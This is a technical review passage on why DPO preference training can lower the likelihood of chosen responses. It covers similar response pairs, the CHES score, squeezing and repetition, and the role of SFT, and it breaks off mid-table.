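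*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni et al., 2025) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to three responses. The only recorded preference favors the first over the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen response has become less likely and the third response, which nobody judged, has become more likely. The SFT loss on the same data reaches zero only when the first response has a probability of one.

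These examples show that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. To study what training does, Fisch and colleagues analyzed a toy language model that picks every token independently from the same distribution. They proved that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response. Probability moves toward strings made up only of the token that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

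A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this. Let the chosen response be "a b" and the rejected one "a c", with all tokens equally likely at first. The shared "a" cancels out of the loss, so each step raises the score of "b" and lowers that of "c". The probability of "a b" rises from 0.11 to 0.16 and then starts to fall. By the time "b" is 20 times as likely as "a", the probability of "a b" has fallen to 0.045 and that of "b b" has risen to 0.90. The loss improves at every step, so gradient descent continues past the point where "a b" was most likely.

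Real language models generate each token based on the earlier ones, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches zero. In a separate test on helpfulness data, Fisch and colleagues' DPO model beat the SFT model it started from in 64.2% of comparisons, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. These solutions are therefore possible endpoints, but a run with well-chosen settings can stop well before reaching them.

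Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute DPO's failure to keep the chosen response likely to the small number of responses it compares. They split an idealized DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of possible responses, into two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often judges prefer it. The second does not depend on the preference labels and penalizes the policy for changing some responses' log probabilities more than others, relative to the reference. If the second term covers every possible response, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference. In practice, DPO computes it only on the recorded pairs, where lowering both log probabilities by the same amount leaves this term unchanged.

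Guo and colleagues also suggest why both responses tend to become less likely together. After pretraining or SFT, both are far more likely than meaningless text, so general forgetting during training will tend to lower their probabilities. Once the margin is large, the loss does little to push them back up, because the weight on a pair is already below 0.05 at a margin of three.

### Does DPO favor suppressing the rejected response?

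In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, which also covers dependence on SFT. They write the loss in terms of two ratios, $x_w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ for the chosen response and $x_l=\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{x_w^{\beta}}{x_w^{\beta}+x_l^{\beta}},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_w}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l}\right|=\frac{x_l}{x_w}$$

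As training raises $x_w$ and lowers $x_l$, the second expression falls below one, which means the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO learns to avoid bad answers faster than it learns to produce good ones. They then plot the gradients as a field of arrows and place a model with weak SFT in the corner where both responses are unlikely. They argue that the arrows there mainly point toward suppressing the rejected response, so the model never properly learns the chosen one.

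The derivatives are correct, but they don't support this conclusion, because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than adjusting the two ratios directly. When a parameter changes, each ratio changes in proportion to its own size, which exactly cancels the imbalance. In the table's second row, for example, the loss is about 67 times as sensitive to $x_l$ as to $x_w$, but $x_w$ is also about 67 times as large as $x_l$. The DPO gradient derived earlier therefore gives the two log probabilities equal and opposite weights throughout training.

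Another problem with the weak-SFT account is that both ratios start at one whenever a model serves as its own reference, however weak its SFT. In their plot, Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to one, which they describe as simulating the absence of a reference model. This gives weak models a different starting point, but the ratio of the two derivatives still depends on the relative size of the probabilities, not their level. It is two-thirds whether the probabilities start at 0.30 and 0.20 or at 0.003 and 0.002.

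Nor can the argument explain a fall in the chosen response. The derivative with respect to $x_w$ always favors raising it, so the most the field could show is a slow rise. A fall requires the two responses to share parameters, which they do in any language model. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the chosen response's log probability by approximately

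$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from raising the likelihood of the chosen response, and the second from lowering that of the rejected one. If the two gradients overlap enough, the second term exceeds the first and the chosen response becomes less likely. The gradients tend to overlap more when the responses are similar. Feng and colleagues mention informally that near-identical responses can weaken the push on the chosen one, but they leave the overlap out of their derivation.

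The paper that analyzes DPO's gradient field reports no experiments and leaves validation to future work. Comparisons on Mistral and Llama show that DPO depends heavily on SFT, but the gradient field doesn't explain why.

### The gradient-imbalance analysis

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a larger theory on nearly the same ratio, but use raw probabilities instead of ratios to the reference model's probabilities. They call the imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses relative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they also model how a training step changes the responses and test a remedy.

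The paper's model gives each response a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. It assumes that the gradients of different logits have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal, so training on one response barely changes another's logit. One of the paper's theorems then implies that a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one's. As above, the imbalance disappears when the calculation uses what training adjusts instead of probabilities. With a single pair, the chosen response always becomes more likely in this model, so the theory can't explain displacement when each prompt has only one pair, which is a common case.

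Ma and colleagues defend the orthogonality assumption by noting that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and they measured a slightly negative average correlation. But two answers to the same prompt aren't random vectors, since they can share most of their words, and an average over many responses is weak evidence about such pairs. The direction of the supposed imbalance also varies by pair, and it disfavors the chosen response only if that response is the more likely of the two.

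The experiments are more useful than the theory. Balanced-DPO, the main remedy, gives more weight to whichever response is more likely. On Llama 7B with the SafeRLHF dataset, it raised the safety rate from 68.2% with ordinary DPO to 86.2% and also improved helpfulness. On Anthropic's dialogue data the gain was smaller, from 78.3% to 81.9%.

However, Balanced-DPO also changes the strength of the loss. When the two responses are about equally likely, each weight is close to one half, so the loss is roughly ordinary DPO with half the beta. Ma and colleagues don't report results for ordinary DPO at that lower beta, so it may account for part of the gain.

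A simpler variant avoids this problem. It leaves the loss value unchanged and gives the chosen response's gradient slightly more weight when that response is already the more likely one. The safety rate rose to 77.7%, which is decent evidence that giving the chosen response more weight can help. But the language-model tests measure rewards and safety, not the probability of chosen responses, and they don't compare models with and without SFT.

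### Why SFT itself makes some decline likely

A fall in the chosen response after SFT can also be a normal consequence of the starting point. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, made this argument a year after two of them, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, had introduced DPO with other co-authors. It begins with the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy:

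$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference. This happens because the reference fits its own responses better, on average, than any other distribution can.

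The chosen response can still become more likely when the average log ratio over the reference policy's responses declines, as in the third row of the table, where its probability triples. But developers often follow the original DPO recipe and run SFT on the chosen responses alone. If the reference policy has learned their distribution exactly, the chosen responses are typical samples from it. The equation then applies to them directly, so their average log ratio can't rise, however well DPO works.

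No SFT model fits its data perfectly, so it helps to write the relation in a more general form. Let $p_w$ be the true distribution of chosen responses. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)-D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how badly the reference policy fits the chosen responses, and it limits how much their average log probability can rise. SFT on those responses makes this term small, so little increase is possible. For a base model the term is large, and the log probability can rise much further. The argument that the chosen responses must become less likely therefore does not apply to a base model, although the DPO loss does not ensure that they become more likely.

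Many pipelines fall between these cases. The strict argument doesn't hold for Zephyr, because its SFT dialogues and chosen responses came from different datasets. With on-policy pairs, both responses come from the reference policy, so the first equation applies to them together. On fresh on-policy pairs, the chosen response's average implicit reward equals half the average margin minus beta times the KL divergence. With beta at 0.1 and an average margin of one, that reward is positive only if the divergence is below five.

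Rafailov and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed above zero. These results match the theory, but they come from one small model on one task.

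The implicit reward only measures change from a model's own starting point, so a positive value doesn't mean the model without SFT is better. If a base model's probability of producing a chosen response rises from 0.003 to 0.009, the implicit reward at a beta of 0.1 is +0.11. If an SFT model's probability of producing the same response falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the implicit reward is −0.11, but the SFT model is still 11 times as likely to produce it.

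Chosen responses can also become less likely without prior SFT. Yin and colleagues trained small code models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, on 2,500 preference pairs and tracked the average log probability of the responses in 500 of them. SFT raised the log probability of the chosen responses throughout. DPO lowered it whether or not SFT came first, though rejected responses and similar ones fell the most. Both model families also come in instruction-tuned versions, so this is evidence about base models only if the team started from the base versions. Either way, the runs without SFT used a reference policy that hadn't first been fitted to these chosen responses, so the KL argument can't explain the decline. Overlapping gradients could explain it, and so could the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to tokens that were already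 likely.

Whether a drop in the chosen response's likelihood does harm depends on the task. Yin and colleagues distinguish code correctness, where a chosen program that passes every test is already good enough, from code efficiency, where a model that moves away from the chosen program may find a faster one. They therefore expect DPO after SFT to help most when the best answer is unknown, and SFT alone to be enough when the data already contain it.

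## How similar response pairs move probability to unwanted answers

When overlapping gradients make a chosen response less likely, the harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" can become more likely to answer "Yes".

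### Responses that differ by a few words

Pal and colleagues, who trained the Smaug models in 2024, gave an early explanation based only on wording. They found that chosen responses lost probability when the two responses in a pair had a small edit distance, meaning that changing a few tokens would turn one into the other. They proposed a modified loss, DPOP, to counter this drop.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, identified which tokens cause this problem. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one has "negative" in place of "positive". The words before the difference cancel out of the loss. At the differing word, DPO works as intended and makes "positive" more likely. The problem comes from the words that follow, which DPO makes more likely after "positive" and less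 likely after "negative", even though the two contexts are nearly identical.

Whether the upward or downward push on the shared words is stronger depends on how well the model already predicts them in each response. Yuan and colleagues, like Pal and colleagues, assume that the model predicts them better after the chosen word than after the rejected one. For example, suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The upward push is then proportional to 0.1 (1 − 0.9) and the downward push to 0.3 (1 − 0.7). If both contexts share the same parameters, "sentiment" becomes less likely in both, and each further shared word adds to the drop in probability.

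Researchers tested the effect of similar responses by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses also contained the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

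Yuan and colleagues call the general problem gradient entanglement. In the earlier notation, the chosen response becomes less likely when $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the chosen one's, as they often observed. If the chosen response has the longer gradient and the overlap is large, both responses can become more likely. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, both responses tended to become less likely.

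This suggests one way SFT could make a fall more likely. A token's gradient tends to shrink as the model predicts the token better, so SFT on the chosen responses should shrink their gradients more than those of the rejected ones. A direct comparison of models with and without SFT gives this idea only mixed support.

### How embeddings decide which tokens gain

Yuan and colleagues also proved that one-token responses are safe if training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues reached the same result, but showed that it no longer holds once the rest of the network can change.

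A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. The inner product $W_z\cdot h$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits of all tokens into probabilities.

For one-token responses, the log odds of the chosen token against the rejected one are $(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})\cdot h$. A DPO step therefore moves $h$ in the direction $d=W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. It also moves the chosen token's unembedding toward $h$ and the rejected one's away from it. Up to a common factor, the logit of any token $z$ changes by

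$$\Delta_z=W_z\cdot d+\lVert h\rVert^2\big(\mathbb{1}[z=y_w]-\mathbb{1}[z=y_l]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The log probability of the chosen token then changes in proportion to

$$\Delta_{y_w}-\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

The chosen token becomes less likely if its logit rises by less than the average change across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This can happen if the two unembeddings in the pair have a large inner product, which reduces the chosen token's gain, or if other likely tokens have unembeddings that point along $d$. Among tokens outside the pair, those whose unembeddings point most strongly along $d$ gain the most.

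An example with one-dimensional embeddings shows how the opposite answer can win. Let the unembedding measure how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. A model that should prefer "No" to "Never" moves its hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is the affirmative direction. If "No" starts at a probability of 0.85, "Never" at 0.10 and "Yes" at 0.05, one unit of movement leaves "No" at 0.45, "Never" at 0.02 and "Yes" at 0.53. The odds of "No" against "Never" have grown from 8.5 to about 23, so the DPO loss has improved. (The example leaves out the change in the unembeddings, which would favor "No".)

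Razin and colleagues measured $d$ for six pairs of words in real models. In every pair, the part of $d$ perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the part along it. The difference was largest for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, where the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part had length 0.16.

If $h$ is frozen, only the second term of $\Delta_z$ remains. The chosen token's logit then rises, the rejected token's falls and all others stay the same, so the chosen token can't become less likely. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that the squeezing effect alone doesn't explain displacement, since the rise in the chosen token's logit always offsets that effect when $h$ is frozen.

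The theory treats each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change independently of the others. In a real network, all hidden embeddings are computed from the same weights, so a weight update that changes one also changes others. The theory also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, so we can't use it to predict where a training run will end.

### One-prompt experiments with and without SFT

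To test whether displacement needs long responses or large datasets, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model might agree or disagree with. Each prompt asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" and gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means. For each pair of answers, they did ten runs, each on a random prompt, with 100 steps of DPO and beta at 0.1. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

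The test covered base models before and after a round of SFT. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of training. The last two columns show that probability's average gain from the first step to the last.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall, SFT first | Largest fall, no SFT | Net gain, SFT first | Net gain, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
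| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.85 | under 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.10 | under 0.03 | 0.12 (5 of 7 runs) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.99 to 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

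The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every setting, so displacement requires neither SFT nor a large dataset. The largest fall averaged 0.59 with SFT and 0.47 without it. It was larger with SFT for four of the six pairs and smaller for the other two. Six pairs are too few to show that SFT makes displacement worse, but nothing in these results suggests that skipping SFT causes it.

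The falls in probability look less alarming next to the net gains. The 0.85 for "No" in OLMo-1B is a high point during training, not the starting probability. In most settings the chosen token's probability rose steeply and then fell, and in some it rose again. This is clearest in Llama-3-8B without SFT, where the probability of "Sure" rose by 0.88 in the first five steps. By step 25 the model strongly favored the token " certain", but by step 100 it favored "Sure" again.

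Razin and colleagues formally define displacement by comparing the model before and after training. By that definition, the base models show almost none, since the chosen token became more likely in every run except perhaps two with Llama-3-8B. The two cases where the chosen token gained almost no probability both had SFT first. In both, most of the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which a user would hardly notice.

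The shift from "No" to "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also brief. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 across all eight remaining runs. By step 25, the probability of the token " no", with a leading space, had risen by 0.90. Catastrophic displacement occurred, but in this case a longer run would have corrected it.

Tokens that differ in meaning from the chosen one gained probability in three of the six settings with SFT and in two of the six without. Both cases without SFT involved Gemma-2B. When the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in seven of ten runs by step 5, but by step 25 "No" was far more probable. When it was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Something" gained probability early on, perhaps because a base model still tends to continue the text instead of answering.

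The SFT in this experiment was unusually weak. The model made a single pass over 1,000 prompts, with labels drawn at random from words of similar meaning, such as "Yes", "Sure" and "Certainly". The chosen word was therefore still fairly unlikely when DPO began and had more room to rise than after ordinary SFT. As a result, the net gains here probably understate the difference between a base model and a well-tuned one.

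### The CHES score for longer responses

A response of many tokens has a hidden embedding at each position. Razin and colleagues showed that the change in the chosen response's probability then also depends on the inner products of these embeddings, both between the chosen and rejected responses and within the chosen one. Each inner product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions.

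These coefficients were positive over 69% of the time on average, across three models and two datasets. Razin and colleagues simplified the result by setting them all to one and leaving out the unembeddings. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Big\rVert^2$$

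Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. The score has the same form as $g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

Developers can compute the score before training by running the model once over the data. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so the same pair may score differently before and after SFT. Comparing the two scores would show whether SFT makes a dataset more or less prone to displacement.

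### Ranking pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr. They ranked the pairs by score and took groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one epoch and measured how the log probability of the chosen responses changed.

The CHES ranking matched the results perfectly. The higher a group's scores, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The same pattern appeared with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and with IPO in place of DPO.

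Edit distance did not predict displacement in this test. When groups were ranked by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in nearly every group, and the few decreases were small. The inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings was no better a predictor.

This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' observation, which concerned nearly identical pairs. UltraFeedback takes its responses from different models, so even its closest pairs probably differ in many places. In the GPT-2 experiment, where the pairs differed by a single word, the probability of the chosen response did fall. Edit distance therefore seems useful for near-copies but not for ordinary chat data.

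The ranking experiment appears to have used models without SFT. Razin and colleagues describe an SFT stage for the one-prompt runs but none for this experiment, and they used Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, not the instruction-tuned versions they name elsewhere. If so, the probability a base model gives to chosen responses can rise or fall depending on the preference pairs used for training, even with the same model, loss and number of examples.

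Response length may explain part of CHES's success. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected response would score 100 × 150 − 100², or 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500.

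Pairs with high CHES scores often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues don't report a ranking by length alone, which would show how much the embeddings add. Length is probably not the whole explanation, though. They also define a version of CHES that uses averages instead of sums, and removing pairs that scored high on it prevented a fall in refusals during safety training.

### Later evidence on similar pairs

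Later work has mostly used the idea of similarity without repeating the CHES ranking. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to similar pairs and reports that chosen responses became less likely on test data, so the problem isn't limited to the pairs a model trains on. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair changed the probability of responses with related meanings but barely affected an unrelated response. In a full dataset, training on one pair could therefore make another pair's chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the preferences in the two pairs don't conflict.

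A similarity measure that takes less compute has worked less well as a filter. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed pairs whose two responses had nearly the same log probability under the reference policy. With this filter, DPO's score on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval fell from 9.71% to 9.41% for one Mistral 7B model and rose from 32.59% to 32.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two very different responses can be equally likely, so the filter may have removed many harmless pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might separate pairs more accurately, but they did not test it.

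*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) discusses CHES but can't resolve the question either, because its loss includes a supervised term that largely prevents the probability of chosen responses from falling. The paper doesn't establish what would happen without that term.

Similar responses can also cause problems when a model trains on answers it has just generated. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how it compares with the group. They made one update per question to small models solving mathematics problems, starting from the original model each time. Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, or became less likely, especially when the incorrect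 answers were almost right or gave the right result in the wrong format.

When Deng and colleagues stopped penalizing bad answers, the probability of correct answers generally rose much more. But average performance in full training was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO, so penalizing bad answers also has benefits. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowers the probability of correct answers gave better results.

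*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models learning to use a search tool. In one case, an incorrect attempt had almost the same embeddings as a correct one. In another, the incorrect attempt was long, unlikely and mostly nonsense, and its many tokens produced a large downward push. The second case may matter more for DPO on a base model, where rejected responses from other sources are often long and unlikely from the start.

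## How pushing down rejected responses produces repetition

DPO can make a chosen response less likely because its wording is similar to the rejected response's, but this can also happen when the two have little in common. When training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely, most other tokens can lose probability too, and the most likely token gains what they lose. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and suggest that it could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference training.

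### One step through the softmax

The softmax gives token $i$ the probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its logit. For a rejected token $l$, the log probability is $z_l-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers it changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

The rejected token's logit falls, as intended, but every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The other logits rise because a larger softmax denominator also makes the rejected token less likely, and raising a more likely token's logit increases the denominator faster.

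In this example, four tokens start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the step size is one. The last column shows the result when the step lowers the most likely token instead of the least likely.

| Token | Start | Change in logit when D is pushed down | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
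| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing D down raises the probability of A alone. B and C become less likely even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more. D's probability was already almost zero, so about nine-tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, neither of which was rejected. Pushing A down instead makes all three other tokens more likely and flattens the distribution.

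Real training steps are far smaller than this one, but training takes many of them. After two unit steps against D, its probability is below 0.001. After five, A has a probability of 0.97. Much of the sharpening therefore happens when D has almost no probability left to lose. DPO limits this by giving a pair less weight as its margin grows.

For small steps, a token other than $l$ gains only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_l$$

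In the example, the threshold is 0.458 − 0.01, or about 0.45, and only A is above it. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely. Both conditions make squeezing worse, as Ren and Sutherland also found.

### When the chosen token cancels the effect

DPO raises a chosen token while lowering a rejected one. Razin and colleagues found that the changes to all other logits cancel if both tokens follow the same text and training can set each logit freely. In that case, there is no squeezing.

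With C chosen and D rejected, the same unit step lowers the probability of A, the most likely token, from 0.60 to 0.52 and raises that of C from 0.09 to 0.21. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts this point but argues that the cancellation breaks down over longer responses.

Suppose the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". The word "I" has no net effect because it is the same in both. "Think" and "don't" both follow "I", so their softmax terms cancel. But training also lowers "believe" after "I don't", with no chosen word to raise in that position. Every rejected token from "believe" onward can cause squeezing, and shared parameters can carry the change to other contexts. Shared parameters can also disrupt the cancellation at earlier positions, where the two contexts are still the same.

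According to the thesis, these leftover effects add up in one direction. Rejected responses all tend to move probability toward whatever is already likely, so their influence accumulates, while the influence of chosen responses spreads out because they raise different tokens in different examples. One rejected response may have little effect on a given chosen response, but a dataset can contain thousands of rejected responses.

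Ren tested this on a toy model with 16 tokens, where each token depends only on the one before. He drew chosen and rejected sequences at random. Training on the chosen sequences alone flattened the model's distributions, while training on both with equal strength sharpened them. Pairing therefore does not always prevent sharpening. But random changes to the logits would make some tokens more likely than others even without squeezing, so the test doesn't show that squeezing caused the sharpening.

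### From sharper distributions to repeated phrases

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by training Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They ran SFT and then DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of other responses, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected answers and strings of random words.

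All of these responses became less likely during DPO. To find which tokens had gained probability, the researchers recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen responses, given the words before it. The average log probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, whereas SFT had raised that of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. Ren's thesis reports a similar rise when the preceding words were random, so the effect wasn't limited to the text in the preference pairs.

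The researchers picked the most likely token again at every check, so these figures show that the distributions became sharper, but not that the same tokens remained the most likely throughout. The model also wouldn't generate the resulting sequence itself, because it predicted each token from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the tokens picked before it.

A sharper distribution can lead to repetition because it leaves the model fewer likely alternatives to repeating a phrase. If a model has a 50% chance of repeating a sentence each time it finishes it, the chance of five repeats in a row is 3%. At 90%, it is 59%. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that transcribe scanned pages, cites work by Holtzman and colleagues showing that a phrase also becomes more probable each time it recurs. The model can then keep repeating the phrase until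 it reaches a length limit.

Ren's thesis calls this the "repeater" effect and gives two examples. In one, the model says goodbye and then keeps thanking the user "for using me" and inviting more requests. In the other, advice about calf exercises turns into a long series of questions that begin "What if it makes you". The thesis doesn't say how often this happens. Squeezing may plausibly cause the repetition, but this link is largely untested, because neither the thesis nor the earlier paper shows that models repeat themselves more as their distributions sharpen.

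Repetition may also come from including formatting tokens in the DPO loss, such as those that mark the start of a turn or the end of an answer. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the developers found that including these tokens could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, so they left them out of the loss for both responses. They hypothesized that the loss was pushing the probability of these tokens up and down at once, because the same tokens appeared in the chosen and rejected responses. Llama 3 had been through SFT before DPO, so a model can develop this problem even after SFT.

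### Rejected text that a base model finds improbable

Squeezing should be worse with off-policy pairs. A model's own samples usually consist of tokens that are fairly likely under the model, and pushing those down tends to spread probability out, as in the last column of the table. Text from another source contains more unlikely tokens. When a base model is trained directly with DPO, the pairs nearly always contain such text, and SFT hasn't made it more probable.

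Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, also conclude that on-policy pairs do less damage, because their rejected responses start with higher probabilities, which take longer to approach zero. The paper's theoretical argument uses derivatives with respect to probabilities, so it has the same flaw as Feng and colleagues' argument.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the ten were chosen responses, four were rejected and two never appeared in the preference data. In the on-policy version, each chosen or rejected response started at a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.04 for the two unseen ones together. The chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the unseen ones gained. By the time the chosen responses began to fall, they were on average the most likely, so squeezing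 alone should have raised them further. The network's shared parameters probably had more influence than squeezing in this case.

Squeezing may not always be worse in a base model, because it acts on individual tokens, and a long answer can be improbable as a whole even if most of its tokens are likely. A base model may assign low probability to the opening of an assistant's answer but not to most of the rest, in which case only a few tokens would cause much squeezing.

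SFT can also make a model more prone to squeezing. Ren and Sutherland found that chosen and rejected responses lost probability faster during DPO when SFT had lasted longer. Their SFT trained only on the chosen responses, which made the rejected ones slightly more likely at first but less likely as training continued. A long SFT stage can therefore leave rejected responses less probable than a short one would and make the model more confident in its top choices.

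The squeezing experiments on language models all ran SFT before DPO, so they don't show how much repetition DPO causes in a base model. The closest evidence is a sample conversation from the Zephyr project that repeats empty turn markers, but it is a single example from a model that had never learned the chat template. A better test would run DPO with the same preference pairs on a base model and on an SFT version of it, counting repeated phrases before and after DPO. The count before DPO is essential because base models often repeat themselves without any preference training.

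### SFT on both responses

If improbable rejected responses cause squeezing, making them more probable before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ordinary DPO. This trains the model to produce the worse answers too, but in many preference pairs both answers are reasonable and one is only slightly better.

They compared this with the usual approach, in which SFT uses only the chosen responses. Both models went through two epochs of SFT and then identical DPO. The table shows how often ChatGPT and Claude 3 preferred the model whose SFT used both responses.

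| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
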